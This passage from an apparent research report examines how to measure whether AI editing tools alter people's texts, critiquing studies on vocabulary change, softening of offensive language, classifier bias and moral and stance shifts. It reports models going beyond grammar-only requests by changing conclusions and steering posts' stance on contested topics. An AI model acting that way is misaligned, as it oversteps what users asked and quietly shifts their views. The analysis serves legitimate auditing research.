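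These figures are probably distances rather than divergences. The charts label the averages "mean distance", and two essays on one topic share so many function words that a divergence above 0.7 would be hard to reach. The distance is the square root of the divergence, so both measures rank the revisions in the same order, but a distance "three times the human level" would mean about nine times the divergence.

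Under the general request, the models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. The comparison is reasonably fair, because both had the same feedback and were free to change the content. But the request was so open that the comparison provides little evidence of whether the changes were unwelcome.

Under the minimal request with feedback, the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. For claude-haiku, the change was larger than under the general request (0.570 against 0.476). A request for only minimal edits should have scored well below the general one, but the prompt for the minimal request asked for a rewrite.

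### Did the grammar edits go beyond the request?

Abdulhai and colleagues say on the project's website that models change meaning more than human editors do, even when asked only for grammar edits. Their evidence for this comes mainly from embeddings, but the vocabulary results allow a separate test because they ran the grammar request with and without expert feedback.

| Model | Average JSD, grammar request with feedback | Average JSD, grammar request alone |
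|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku | 0.320 | 0.189 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.375 | 0.252 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.479 | 0.284 |

With feedback, all three models changed the vocabulary more than the students typically did. Without feedback, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini fell within the usual human range, and claude-haiku fell slightly below it. The charts for parts of speech show a similar contrast, with a scale that extends only to about −10% for the grammar request alone but to −40% with feedback.

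The feedback matters because it called for changes of substance. *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample in which an expert tells a student that the statement of their position is unclear, the order of ideas is inconsistent, and the essay has no rebuttal. A model given these comments and asked to revise for grammar has two conflicting instructions. If it sharpens the essay's position or adds the other side's case, an auditor can't confidently call the change unrequested.

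The students followed the same advice, so their revisions are a poor baseline for a grammar check. Annotators sorted 1,627 revised sentences from the first round by purpose. They labeled 997 (61%) as content changes, including 154 changes to claims, and 125 (8%) as spelling or grammar corrections. The average essay grew from 516 to 568 words.

This weakness in the baseline also makes the results without feedback look better than they should. A model that only corrected grammar should change much less vocabulary than a student reworking an argument, yet the models changed about as much. Even if the figures are distances, squaring them implies that the models replaced at least 18 to 42 words in an essay of average length. By comparison, in the 42 essays that annotators also labelled phrase by phrase, students made about three spelling or grammar corrections each.

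The students may have missed many errors, so some of the extra changes were probably legitimate. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models did more than correct grammar. That doesn't show that they changed any values, since replacing "a lot of" with "many" adds as much to the count as replacing "must" with "may".

An auditor could build a better baseline from the same collection by applying only the students' grammar and spelling corrections to their first drafts. Professional copy-editors working from the grammar prompt would produce an even better baseline, because they would catch more of the errors.

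The annotation scheme is also useful for sorting a model's edits. It classes a rewording as a change of claim if it affects what the essay claims, no matter how few words change. Kashefi and colleagues trained a program to separate content changes from surface ones. It classified 93% of revised sentences correctly, compared with 58% for always guessing the more common type. The program was trained on human revisions, so an auditor would need to test it on model edits first.

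### More emotional language, in both directions

Using the NRC lexicon, Abdulhai and colleagues also found that general revisions raised the rate of positive words by 37–54%, negative words by 24–38%, and words associated with trust by 17–53%. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. Emotional language also rose under the minimal request. The shifts were larger when the models had no feedback, so the feedback doesn't explain them.

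The researchers suggest that models recast arguments in more optimistic terms. The positive words did rise more, but the simultaneous rise in negative words makes this less convincing. The models also cut many pronouns, and removing function words raises every emotional category. The effect is unlikely to account for an increase of 50%, though. (The paper's introduction says that both kinds of sentiment roughly doubled, which is well above its detailed figures.)

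More formal wording could account for some of the rest, if the lexicon covers formal words better than casual ones. A log-odds table of the emotion words would help settle this. The rise would mostly reflect vocabulary if "benefits" and "risks" had replaced "perks" and "problems". It would be evidence of a change in values if the models had added "promising" and "transformative" to sentences that had no such praise.

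### Changed conclusions

The study says that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but it gives examples instead of a count. Readers can't tell whether this happened in two of the 86 essays or in forty, or how often it happened without feedback.

The longer samples in the paper are more mixed. One student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help" and kept that sentence when revising. The grammar edit by gpt-5-mini keeps the comparison but qualifies it with "likely" and "the near term", and adds a clause supporting continued testing. The minimal edit drops the conclusion in favour of "serious trade-offs", though it still includes advice against replacing all existing cars. The general edit keeps the student's position, but rewords it as the risks outweighing the advantages.

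Word counts would pick up parts of these changes. A log-odds table might list "likely" and "trade-offs" among the words gained, if the model added them to enough essays. A lexicon that counted "hindrance" as negative and "help" as positive would score the original verdict and the grammar edit the same way. To count changed conclusions, someone has to read both versions of all 86 essays and record what each version recommends.

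### Neutral essays and peer reviews

The study did count conclusions in a separate experiment, which used essays on whether money leads to happiness. GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among those who had no access to one. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

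The researchers randomly assigned people to have access to a chatbot or not, but participants with access decided how much to use it. Of the 55 who had access, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, and the researchers analysed those 28 separately. People with no firm opinion may have been more inclined to let the chatbot write the essay, in which case some of the neutrality in those essays came from the participants' own views. Comparing all 55 with the 45 controls would avoid this problem. The sample size also differs between versions of the work. The abstract of *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* (2026) reports 50 users instead of 100.

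The researchers also compared about 9,000 peer reviews that a detector classed as AI-written with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers from a machine-learning conference. Praise for clarity was about a third less common in the AI-written reviews, and praise for reproducibility was more than twice as common, which suggests that models apply different standards. Scores were also higher in the AI-written reviews, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The difference is about 7%, although the researchers report it as 10% in one place and a full point in another.

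Neither comparison uses edit pairs. Most of the heavy chatbot users had no finished draft for the model to distort, and each AI-written review is a separate text from the human one. But the happiness experiment's logs contain some original drafts, because a few participants pasted one in and asked for advice. One wrote that money "is not needed for happiness" and asked how to make the draft clearer. After two rounds of suggestions, the final essay said that money was "not strictly necessary". A word count would pick up the new "strictly", which usually strengthens a claim but here weakens it.

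## Scoring sensitivity with classifiers

A word list gives "cheat" the same score whether the writer makes the accusation or quotes it. A classifier may be able to tell the two apart. It can also give a text a sensitivity score, which measures how offensive or taboo the language is. Scoring edit pairs this way takes five steps:

1. Define a few classes of language and number them from least to most sensitive.
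2. Shuffle originals and edited versions together, and have people assign each text to a class without telling them which texts are edited.
3. Train a classifier on some of these labels, or write a prompt that asks a language model to pick a class.
4. Compare its labels with people's labels on other texts, then use it to score both versions of every pair.
5. Subtract the original's class number from the edited version's, and average the differences.

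Hiding which texts are edited matters because raters who expect a model to soften language may see softening where there is none.

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, calculate the average separately for each class of original:

shift for class c = sum of (edited class − original class) ÷ number of edited versions

The sum covers only originals in class c. Suppose two originals are in class 3, and a model paraphrases each three times. If the paraphrases of one fall in classes 1, 2 and 3, and those of the other in classes 2, 2 and 3, the differences add up to −5. Dividing by the six paraphrases gives a shift of about −0.83, so the paraphrases are on average a little less than one class milder.

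### How GPT-4o-mini paraphrased offensive sentences

Ferrara and colleagues wanted to know whether a model tones down offensive language when nobody asks it to. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries, concentrating on racial, homophobic and transphobic slurs and misogynistic terms. For each expression, they took up to 45 sentences from a large corpus of web pages, 23,347 in all. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times to paraphrase each sentence, with no guidance on style. This produced 70,041 responses, of which only 232 were refusals.

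Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. They used four classes:

- Formal/Polite (1): respectful or refined language
- Informal (2): casual language that isn't offensive, including slang and dialect grammar
- Derogatory (3): insulting or demeaning language, including slurs
- Taboo (4): profane or obscene language

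Two people rated each sentence independently. Nobody told them which sentences were paraphrases, but each rater's batch of 500 contained both versions of a pair, so they may have recognised some. They could answer "Difficult to say", and 2,269 of the 2,500 sentences received a label.

| Class of original | Average shift (standard deviation) | Share that kept their class |
|---|---|---|
| Formal/Polite | +0.16 (0.46) | 87.1% |
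| Informal | −0.38 (0.59) | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 (0.90) | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.7 (0.94) | 15.6% |

More than half of the Taboo sentences became Informal, and 58.9% of the Derogatory ones became Informal or Formal/Polite. The Derogatory sentences dropped by about one class and the Taboo sentences by about two. The milder classes shifted by less than 0.5, which the researchers treat as negligible.

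Grouping sentences by their original score invites regression to the mean, so rating errors could have produced part of this pattern. Bowker's symmetry test helps to rule out that explanation, because it checks whether sentences moved from one class to another about as often as they moved the other way. For each pair of classes, it calculates:

(moves in one direction − moves in the other)² ÷ total moves between the two

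If 60 sentences went from Derogatory to Informal and 15 went from Informal to Derogatory, that pair would contribute 45² ÷ 75 = 27. Four classes make six such pairs, and their total in the study was 138.3, where about 12.6 is enough for significance at the 5% level. Errors that affected originals and paraphrases equally would have moved about as many sentences in one direction as in the other, so they can't explain a total this large.

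This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini softened these sentences, but weaker evidence of what models do when people ask them to edit. A paraphrase needs new wording, so the model had to either replace or keep each slur, whereas a request to correct grammar gives it no reason to change a slur. The study also has no human-edit baseline, and people asked to paraphrase a sentence containing a slur might well choose milder wording too.

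The sentences were 3 to 40 words long and shown without context, so neither the model nor the raters could identify slurs that were quoted or used as a joke between friends. The sentences also contained far more slurs than most writing does. If 1% of the sentences in someone's emails were derogatory, a shift of −0.87 in those sentences' scores would change the overall average by less than 0.01.

GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and there appears to be no direct replication on a 2026 model. The closest recent results are mixed. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that when models rewrote people's emails, they became more formal and more empathetic, which is consistent with softening. But in the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, both positive and negative words became more common.

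*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined rewrites of several varieties of English and found that models often removed the phrases writers use to be tactful or show respect. It reports losses of 71.5% for these phrases and 37.1% for distinctive vocabulary. It also reports an overall loss of 10.26%, which can't be an average of those two figures, so the sizes of the losses are uncertain. But if models do tend to remove these phrases, a rewrite can lose politeness as well as rudeness.

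Translation provides weak evidence against general softening. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), a model judge found no fault in 94.6% of Polish translations of English social media posts, many of them on heated subjects. Softened tone was one of several minor problems in the rest. A judge could easily miss mild softening, and translators have more reason than editors to preserve an insult.

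### Good averages from poor labels

Expert raters are expensive, so Ferrara and colleagues tested 12 automated scorers on the same sentences. Six were open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. Each received a sentence and the names of the four classes, and had to pick a class. The other six were traditional classifiers trained on 80% of the experts' labels, using only each sentence's word counts. The table shows three of each kind.

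| Scorer | Formal/Polite | Informal | Derogatory | Taboo | Labels that match the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.16 | −0.38 | −0.87 | −1.7 | |
| Small neural network (trained) | +0.32 | −0.34 | −0.87 | −1.67 | 55% |
| Naïve Bayes (trained) | +0.23 | −0.27 | −0.82 | −2.00 | 49% |
| Linear SVM (trained) | +0.35 | −0.24 | −1.00 | −2.14 | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B (prompted) | +0.12 | −0.54 | −1.18 | −1.34 | 52% |
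| Llama 3.1 8B (prompted) | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.52 | −2.33 | 43% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini (prompted) | +0.21 | +0.03 | −0.32 | −0.90 | 35% |

The small neural network came very close to the experts' averages for the two offensive classes. To compare all the scorers, the researchers squared the gap between each scorer's shift and the experts' shift, then averaged the squares over the classes, so 0 is a perfect match. Their published figures match this formula only if the Taboo class is left out. With Taboo included, the prompted models score between 0.06 and 0.38, and four of the trained classifiers score between 0.01 and 0.07. The other two classifiers never assigned an original to Taboo, so they have no shift for that class.

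Simple word counts therefore reproduced the average shifts about as well as the best prompted model, and usually better. But the comparison somewhat favored the trained classifiers, because they had learned from these particular experts, who worked from definitions and examples, while the language models got only the class names. The paper also doesn't say whether the trained classifiers' shifts come only from sentences outside their training data.

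The scorers labelled individual sentences with only 35% to 55% accuracy, where random guessing among four classes would give 25%. Scorers and raters may have disagreed partly because some sentences are hard for people to classify too, but the paper doesn't report how often the two raters of a sentence agreed. A correct change score generally requires correct labels for both versions of a sentence. If a scorer is right 55% of the time and its errors on the two versions are independent, it labels both correctly in only about 30% of pairs (0.55²).

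An invented example shows how a scorer can get the average right and still be wrong about most of the edits.

| Pair | Experts: original → edited | Scorer: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| 2 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 1 |
| 4 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| 5 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| **Average shift** | **−0.6** | **−0.6** |

The scorer matches the experts on six of the ten labels, slightly better than any real scorer in the study, and its average shift is exactly right. But an auditor who used it to choose which edits to read would read pairs 3 and 4, where the model softened nothing, and skip pairs 1 and 2, where the model did soften the text.

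Matching averages may describe different sentences, because each scorer's shifts are grouped by its own labels. Llama's F1 for Taboo was 0.05, so the sentences it labeled Taboo barely overlapped with the ones the experts did. Its shift of −2.33 and the experts' −1.7 therefore mostly reflect different sentences, and the gap between them doesn't show how much Llama exaggerates.

### When the edit changes the scorer's mistakes

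Averaging removes errors only if they cancel out. Suppose a share p of the texts are really offensive. The share that a scorer flags is:

share flagged = p × (rate of correct flags) + (1 − p) × (rate of false flags)

If an edit changes the rate of false flags, the share flagged will change even when p doesn't. This is differential measurement error, and even ordinary words such as "you" can cause it.

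Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. All seven models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often. Haiku called a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when "they" replaced "you".

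Models that edit for formality may well remove direct address, for example by changing "you should check the lease" to "tenants should check the lease". A scorer biased against direct address could then rate the edited texts as less toxic. Yue and Vance's main test case was a different comparison, in which Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as replies got deeper into a thread, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise without changing the views the comments expressed.

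A classifier that agrees well with people can still get a trend wrong. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Gemma 3 did (0.31 against 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling. To fix such errors, Yue and Vance have people label a carefully chosen sample and use those labels to correct the scorer's estimate. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's ratings had shown.

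The scorer can also change between measurements. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, became the standard toxicity scorer in research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it and reports that Google sometimes retrained it without announcing the change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An auditor who scored the originals before such an update and the edited versions after it would have found a large softening effect that the edits did not cause.

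Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed any change after the opening lines of an essay. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat an audit that relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with fixed version numbers. An auditor who uses a model as a judge should also publish the prompt and settings.

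### Dialect bias

Correcting someone's dialect can also look like softening. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "I ain't bothering nobody" means the same as "I am not bothering anyone" in standard American English. Changing the first to the second may well be unwelcome, but it doesn't soften the denial. On the scale that Ferrara and colleagues used, the edit could still lower the score by a full class, because their definition of Informal includes dialect grammar.

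Toxicity classifiers have long had a more serious problem with this dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained word-count classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, then ran them on tweets by people whose language was typical of either Black or white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put the first group's tweets in a negative class significantly more often. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's.

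The two groups were tweeting about different things, so some of the gap could be real. Comparing only tweets that contained the same offensive keyword usually narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. People's labels are part of the cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its probable dialect. Expert labels can therefore pass the bias on to a classifier, and an auditor can reduce it by telling raters about the dialect or hiring raters who speak it.

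Newer classifiers have the same problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used neural toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. These tweets weren't matched for content either, and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless.

Comparing matched texts is closer to an audit. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) pairs 17,479 real tweets with standard English translations and asks six open-weight models to label both versions as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Faulty translations could explain some of these differences, so the researchers also looked only at tweets that kept the same label when translated back into dialect and whose back-translations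 native speakers found natural. Gemma 3 still labelled the two versions differently in about 13% of these pairs. Sentiment isn't the same as sensitivity, but the result shows that a change of dialect alone can change a model's judgement of a text.

The same six models preferred to continue a tweet in standard English even when it began in African American English. If models also standardise dialect when they edit, a biased scorer will rate the edited texts as less offensive than the originals. The auditor would then see the largest "softening" in texts by Black writers, although some of it would come from the scorer's bias.

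Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) reported a more reassuring result in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. Three language models judged toxicity in 60 language varieties, with an average dialect consistency of 96%. This figure compares a model's accuracy on a dialect with its accuracy on the standard variety, and the models agreed with human labels only about 49% of the time. A model could score 100% for consistency while misjudging half the sentences in each variety, rating the dialect too harshly and the standard too mildly. Most of the dialect texts were also synthetic or machine-translated.

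An auditor can measure the bias with control edits. Speakers of the dialect write standard versions of a set of texts without changing their meaning, and the scorer rates both versions. Any average shift in score is the scorer's error for that kind of edit, and the auditor should report it next to the shift for the model's edits.

### What a sensitivity score leaves out

The four classes from Formal/Polite to Taboo combine at least three things, though they look like a single scale. The step from Informal to Formal/Polite is about register, Derogatory is about insults, and Taboo is about obscenity. One original sentence in the study greeted someone with a homophobic slur and then asked a crudely worded question about HIV risk. One paraphrase replaced the slur with "individual" and kept the crude wording, while another also changed the question to refer to "oral sex". A single class number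 can't distinguish dropping the slur, which removes possible contempt for a person, from rewording the question, which only makes it more clinical.

A text can also contain a slur without being hostile. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" as well as an insult that uses the same word. According to Sabadin and colleagues, four older classifiers recognised only 18–40% of such reclaimed uses as harmless, although they handled friendly swearing almost perfectly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports a similar problem in LlamaGuard 3, an open safety classifier, which flagged reclaimed uses at high rates for two of the three slurs studied. If a model changed "queer rights" to "minority rights", such a classifier might score the text as less hateful, even though the edit had replaced a name that the group chose for itself.

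Many value judgements contain no offensive language. In the six test pairs from earlier in the report, reversing the comparison between perks and cons would leave the essay in the same class, as would changing "must" to "may wish to" or removing the manager from the sentence about the leaking tank. The call for balance is polite. Raters might disagree about "illegal immigrants", but many would put both versions of that sentence in the same class. The control edit is the most likely to change class, because expanding "can't" and "it's" makes the sentence more formal.

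Perspective can perform poorly even on concepts close to toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human labels for political incivility. A classifier that detects incivility this poorly is unlikely to detect a change in the policy a speaker recommends.

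## Scoring moral content and stance

A polite sentence can still blame someone or defend a policy, so an auditor also needs to score moral content and stance. A moral-content score estimates which moral concerns a text raises, and a stance score estimates which side of an issue it supports.

Moral content and stance can vary independently. "The curfew hurts families who work nights" and "The curfew breaks the city's own laws" both oppose the curfew, but for different moral reasons. "Banning abortion harms women" and "Abortion harms the unborn" both raise the moral concern of harm, but support opposite sides.

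### The five moral foundations

Most automated moral scoring relies on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed to explain why moral systems differ across cultures but share themes. Its original version has five foundations, each pairing a virtue with a vice:

- Care/harm: protecting others or making them suffer
- Fairness/cheating: acting justly or exploiting people
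- Loyalty/betrayal: standing by one's group or abandoning it
- Authority/subversion: respecting rules and traditions or defying them
- Purity/degradation: protecting what people hold sacred or defiling it

The theory describes what people moralise about, not who is right. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found that liberals relied on care and fairness more than on the other three foundations, while conservatives used all five more equally. An edit that replaced an appeal to tradition with an appeal to compassion could therefore make a writer sound more liberal without changing the policy they support.

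Because each foundation covers both a virtue and its vice, "The fee is fair" and "The fee is unfair" should both score high on fairness. A broad category can also hide a change of principle. Changing "Everyone should get the same bonus" to "Everyone should get the bonus they earned" replaces equality with merit, but the five-foundation version counts both as fairness. (Haidt, Graham and their collaborators split the two in 2023.)

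### Twelve models revise, rewrite and continue

In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change a text's moral content when nobody asks them to. They used 12 open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, including four that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. They asked each model to "revise", "rewrite" or "continue" a text and return only the result.

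The 20,980 texts were tweets, Reddit posts and news sentences that people had already labelled. Half involved at least one of the five moral foundations and half involved none. The researchers kept only texts that the classifier ME2-BERT labelled exactly as people had, which probably favoured clearer cases. ME2-BERT then scored each version from 0 to 1 on every foundation.

To measure the change in intensity, which they call vertical shift, Greco and colleagues first adjust each score x:

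adjusted score = x + 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (x − 0.5)))

The change in moral content is the edited version's adjusted score minus the original's, averaged over the five foundations. The adjustment gives extra weight to changes that cross 0.5, the point at which the classifier counts a foundation as present. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as 0.22, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.11.

Their other measure, horizontal shift, is the change in ranking. Five foundations make ten pairs, and the measure is the share of pairs whose order reverses:

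change in ranking = reversed pairs ÷ 10

Suppose a model changes the sentence about families who work nights to the one about the city's laws, and the classifier gives these invented scores:

| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Edited version | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Change in adjusted score | −1.05 | 0 | +1.05 | 0 | 0 |

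The change in intensity is (−1.05 + 1.05) ÷ 5 = 0, although the moral argument is completely different. But the ranking changes by 0.3, because three of the ten pairs have reversed: care has fallen below fairness and authority, and authority has risen above fairness.

In the study, revising and rewriting hardly changed the average intensity. The results for all 12 models lay between −0.03 and 0.05, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The table shows four of them.

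| Model | Intensity: revise | Intensity: rewrite | Intensity: continue | Ranking: revise | Ranking: rewrite | Ranking: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.018 | +0.015 | +0.386 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.304 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | −0.014 | +0.022 | +0.454 | 0.199 | 0.221 | 0.303 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +0.039 | +0.049 | +0.339 | 0.168 | 0.232 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, altered not to refuse | +0.011 | +0.004 | +0.223 | 0.082 | 0.123 | 0.277 |

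Rankings changed more clearly, by 0.08 to 0.22 when models revised texts and by 0.12 to 0.25 when they rewrote them. Continuation raised the intensity by 0.22 to 0.45. When models continued texts with no moral content, they often introduced some, mostly about authority and loyalty. But continuing a text requires new material, so this result is weak evidence about editing.

The scorer responds to added moral content, so the near-zero figures aren't due to a score that never changes. When the prompt asked models to make any moral content more explicit, revising raised the intensity by 0.18 to 0.85. There is less evidence that the scorer can detect weakened moral content. In another test, the researchers named a moral foundation and asked the models to strengthen or weaken it. Strengthening raised the intensity by 0.20 to 0.70 under "revise". Weakening lowered it by at most 0.21, and for two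 models it rose slightly. Either the models are bad at toning down moral language or the classifier doesn't fully detect the reduction. The second possibility would matter more to an auditor looking for softened judgements.

A smaller test with GPT-4o gave similar results for plain rewriting, so the finding may not be limited to small open models. There was no human-edit baseline.

### What a near-zero average can hide

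Real changes can cancel out twice in the signed average, first across the foundations within a text and then across texts. In the curfew example, averaging the absolute changes would give 0.42 instead of 0. Greco and colleagues chose a signed measure because an unsigned one can't show whether moral content rose or fell, but an audit can report both measures.

Small averages can also come from large changes in a minority of texts. If one foundation rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the others stay the same, the intensity of that text changes by 1.05 ÷ 5 = 0.21. If this happened in a quarter of the texts and the rest didn't change, the average change would be about 0.05, the top of the range for revising and rewriting.

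The researchers also checked each moral foundation separately and found none that models systematically raised or lowered. This makes it less likely that models in general replaced one moral concern with another, such as care with authority. It doesn't rule out changes that went in opposite directions in different texts.

The ranking measure avoids this cancellation but picks up trivial changes. If a text raises only one moral concern, the other four scores may all be close to zero, and six of the ten pairs compare those four with each other. If the purity score rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and passes a loyalty score of 0.03, that adds 0.1 to the change in ranking. An average of 0.1 or 0.2 could therefore mean that models often changed the main moral argument, or that they reordered foundations that were barely present in the text. A more informative measure would count how often the highest-scoring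 foundation changed, using only texts where it started above 0.5.

### Word lists and trained classifiers against human labels

Greco and colleagues chose ME2-BERT after comparing four scorers on 80,700 texts that people had labelled with at least one moral foundation. MoralStrength and DDR start from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. MoralStrength adds ratings of how strongly each word relates to a foundation, and DDR compares the text's embedding with those of the listed words. MoralBERT and ME2-BERT are neural classifiers trained on labelled texts.

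| Scorer | Type | Texts matched | Share of 80,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | Trained classifier | 10,767 | 13.3% |
| ME2-BERT | Trained classifier | 10,490 | 13.0% |
| DDR | Word list with embeddings | 4,727 | 5.9% |
| MoralStrength | Weighted word list | 1,199 | 1.5% |

The trained classifiers matched more than twice as many texts as DDR and about nine times as many as MoralStrength. MoralBERT's narrow lead comes from the Twitter and Reddit collections, which were part of its training data. ME2-BERT did better on the other three collections.

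All four counts are low, partly because a match appears to require the right answer on all five foundations. A scorer that was right about each foundation two thirds of the time, with independent errors, would match only 13% of texts (0.67⁵). The researchers also used a cutoff of 0.5 for every scorer, which may have suited the word-list scores less well. Still, even the best scorer disagreed with people on at least one foundation in almost seven of every eight texts.

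Other researchers report that word lists do badly at this task. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) describes their accuracy as very low, and *EMONA* (2024) notes that they label too many texts because they contain common words. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that trained classifiers often do worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Text edited by a model may well be one of those kinds.

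On the texts selected for the main experiment, MoralBERT's agreement with ME2-BERT ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the foundation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ME2-BERT's labels match the human labels on those texts, so these figures also measure MoralBERT's agreement with people. DDR reached 0.18 to 0.42. MoralStrength stayed close to zero, so any pattern an auditor found with it in a set of edits would be very weak evidence of a change in moral content.

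### How a stance score works

A stance score needs a stated position, such as support for feminism, and texts that people have labelled as for or against it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, built theirs from embeddings. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of all the texts in favour and, separately, of all those against. A new text gets a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) according to which average it is closer to:

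stance score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d ÷ T))

Here d is the text's cosine similarity to the "in favour" average minus its similarity to the "against" average, and T is a setting that controls how sharply the score changes with d. If T is 0.05, a post with similarities of 0.62 and 0.58 has d = 0.04 and scores 0.69. If an edit changes the similarities to 0.66 and 0.56, d becomes 0.10 and the score rises to 0.88.

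The researchers did this with five embedding models per topic and averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined score put 87% of the tweets and 90% of the longer arguments on the correct side. Accuracy was lowest for tweets about feminism, at 82%. These figures are slightly inflated because the averages used for classification included the texts being classified. A fairer test used averages from one collection to classify abortion texts from the other, and accuracy stayed at 83–84%.

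The score measures confidence rather than strength of opinion, so a mild but explicit endorsement could score higher than a passionate post that never names its subject. In one of the paper's examples, a woman wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world apparently made her ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration of support for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The edit removed the sarcasm and made the post more explicit, but it is harder to say whether the new version expresses a stronger feminist view.

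### Nine models improve posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and GPT-5.6 Luna, from five model families. In the part of the study closest to editing, they gave the models tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and used three prompts to request an improved, a more engaging or a more polished version. They also used a system prompt each time to instruct the model to make the post clear and concise while "keeping the user's voice and meaning", in two or three sentences. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years.

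The models also drafted posts from one-sentence arguments on eight topics. Abortion appeared in both parts, so there were 13 distinct topics in total. Drafting gives a model more freedom than editing, so the drafting results are weaker evidence about edits.

For the main analysis, the researchers sampled up to 200 tweets on each side of a topic. Each model edited every tweet five times under each of the three prompts. The researchers defined bias as the edited version's stance score minus the original's. They analysed it with a mixed-effects model, a regression that can account for the fact that each model produced 15 edited versions of each tweet.

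The regression's intercept is the average change over posts on both sides of the topic. A positive intercept means that edits moved posts towards "in favour" overall. These invented figures show what it registers:

| Pattern | Average change, posts in favour | Average change, posts against | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post moves towards "in favour" | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Every post moves towards the middle | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
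| Every post becomes more extreme | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Like the averages in the earlier homogenization example, the intercept would miss a model that made everyone more neutral, so an auditor should report the average change for each side as well. (To reproduce the intercepts in the table, the regression must code the two sides symmetrically, for example as −½ and +½. With a code of 0 and 1, the intercept would describe only one side.)

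Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them the other way. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, although the bias wasn't statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. In the drafting part of the study, models favoured gun control and marijuana legalisation. The University of Oxford's summary, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, adds that they pushed against the death penalty.

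### Do models edit towards their own opinions?

To test whether the edits reflected the models' own views, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored these statements with the same classifiers. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias (0.41²). Even this figure may be too high. If the classifiers tend to score model-written prose on some topics as "in favour", that error would raise both the opinion and bias scores on those topics and contribute to the correlation.

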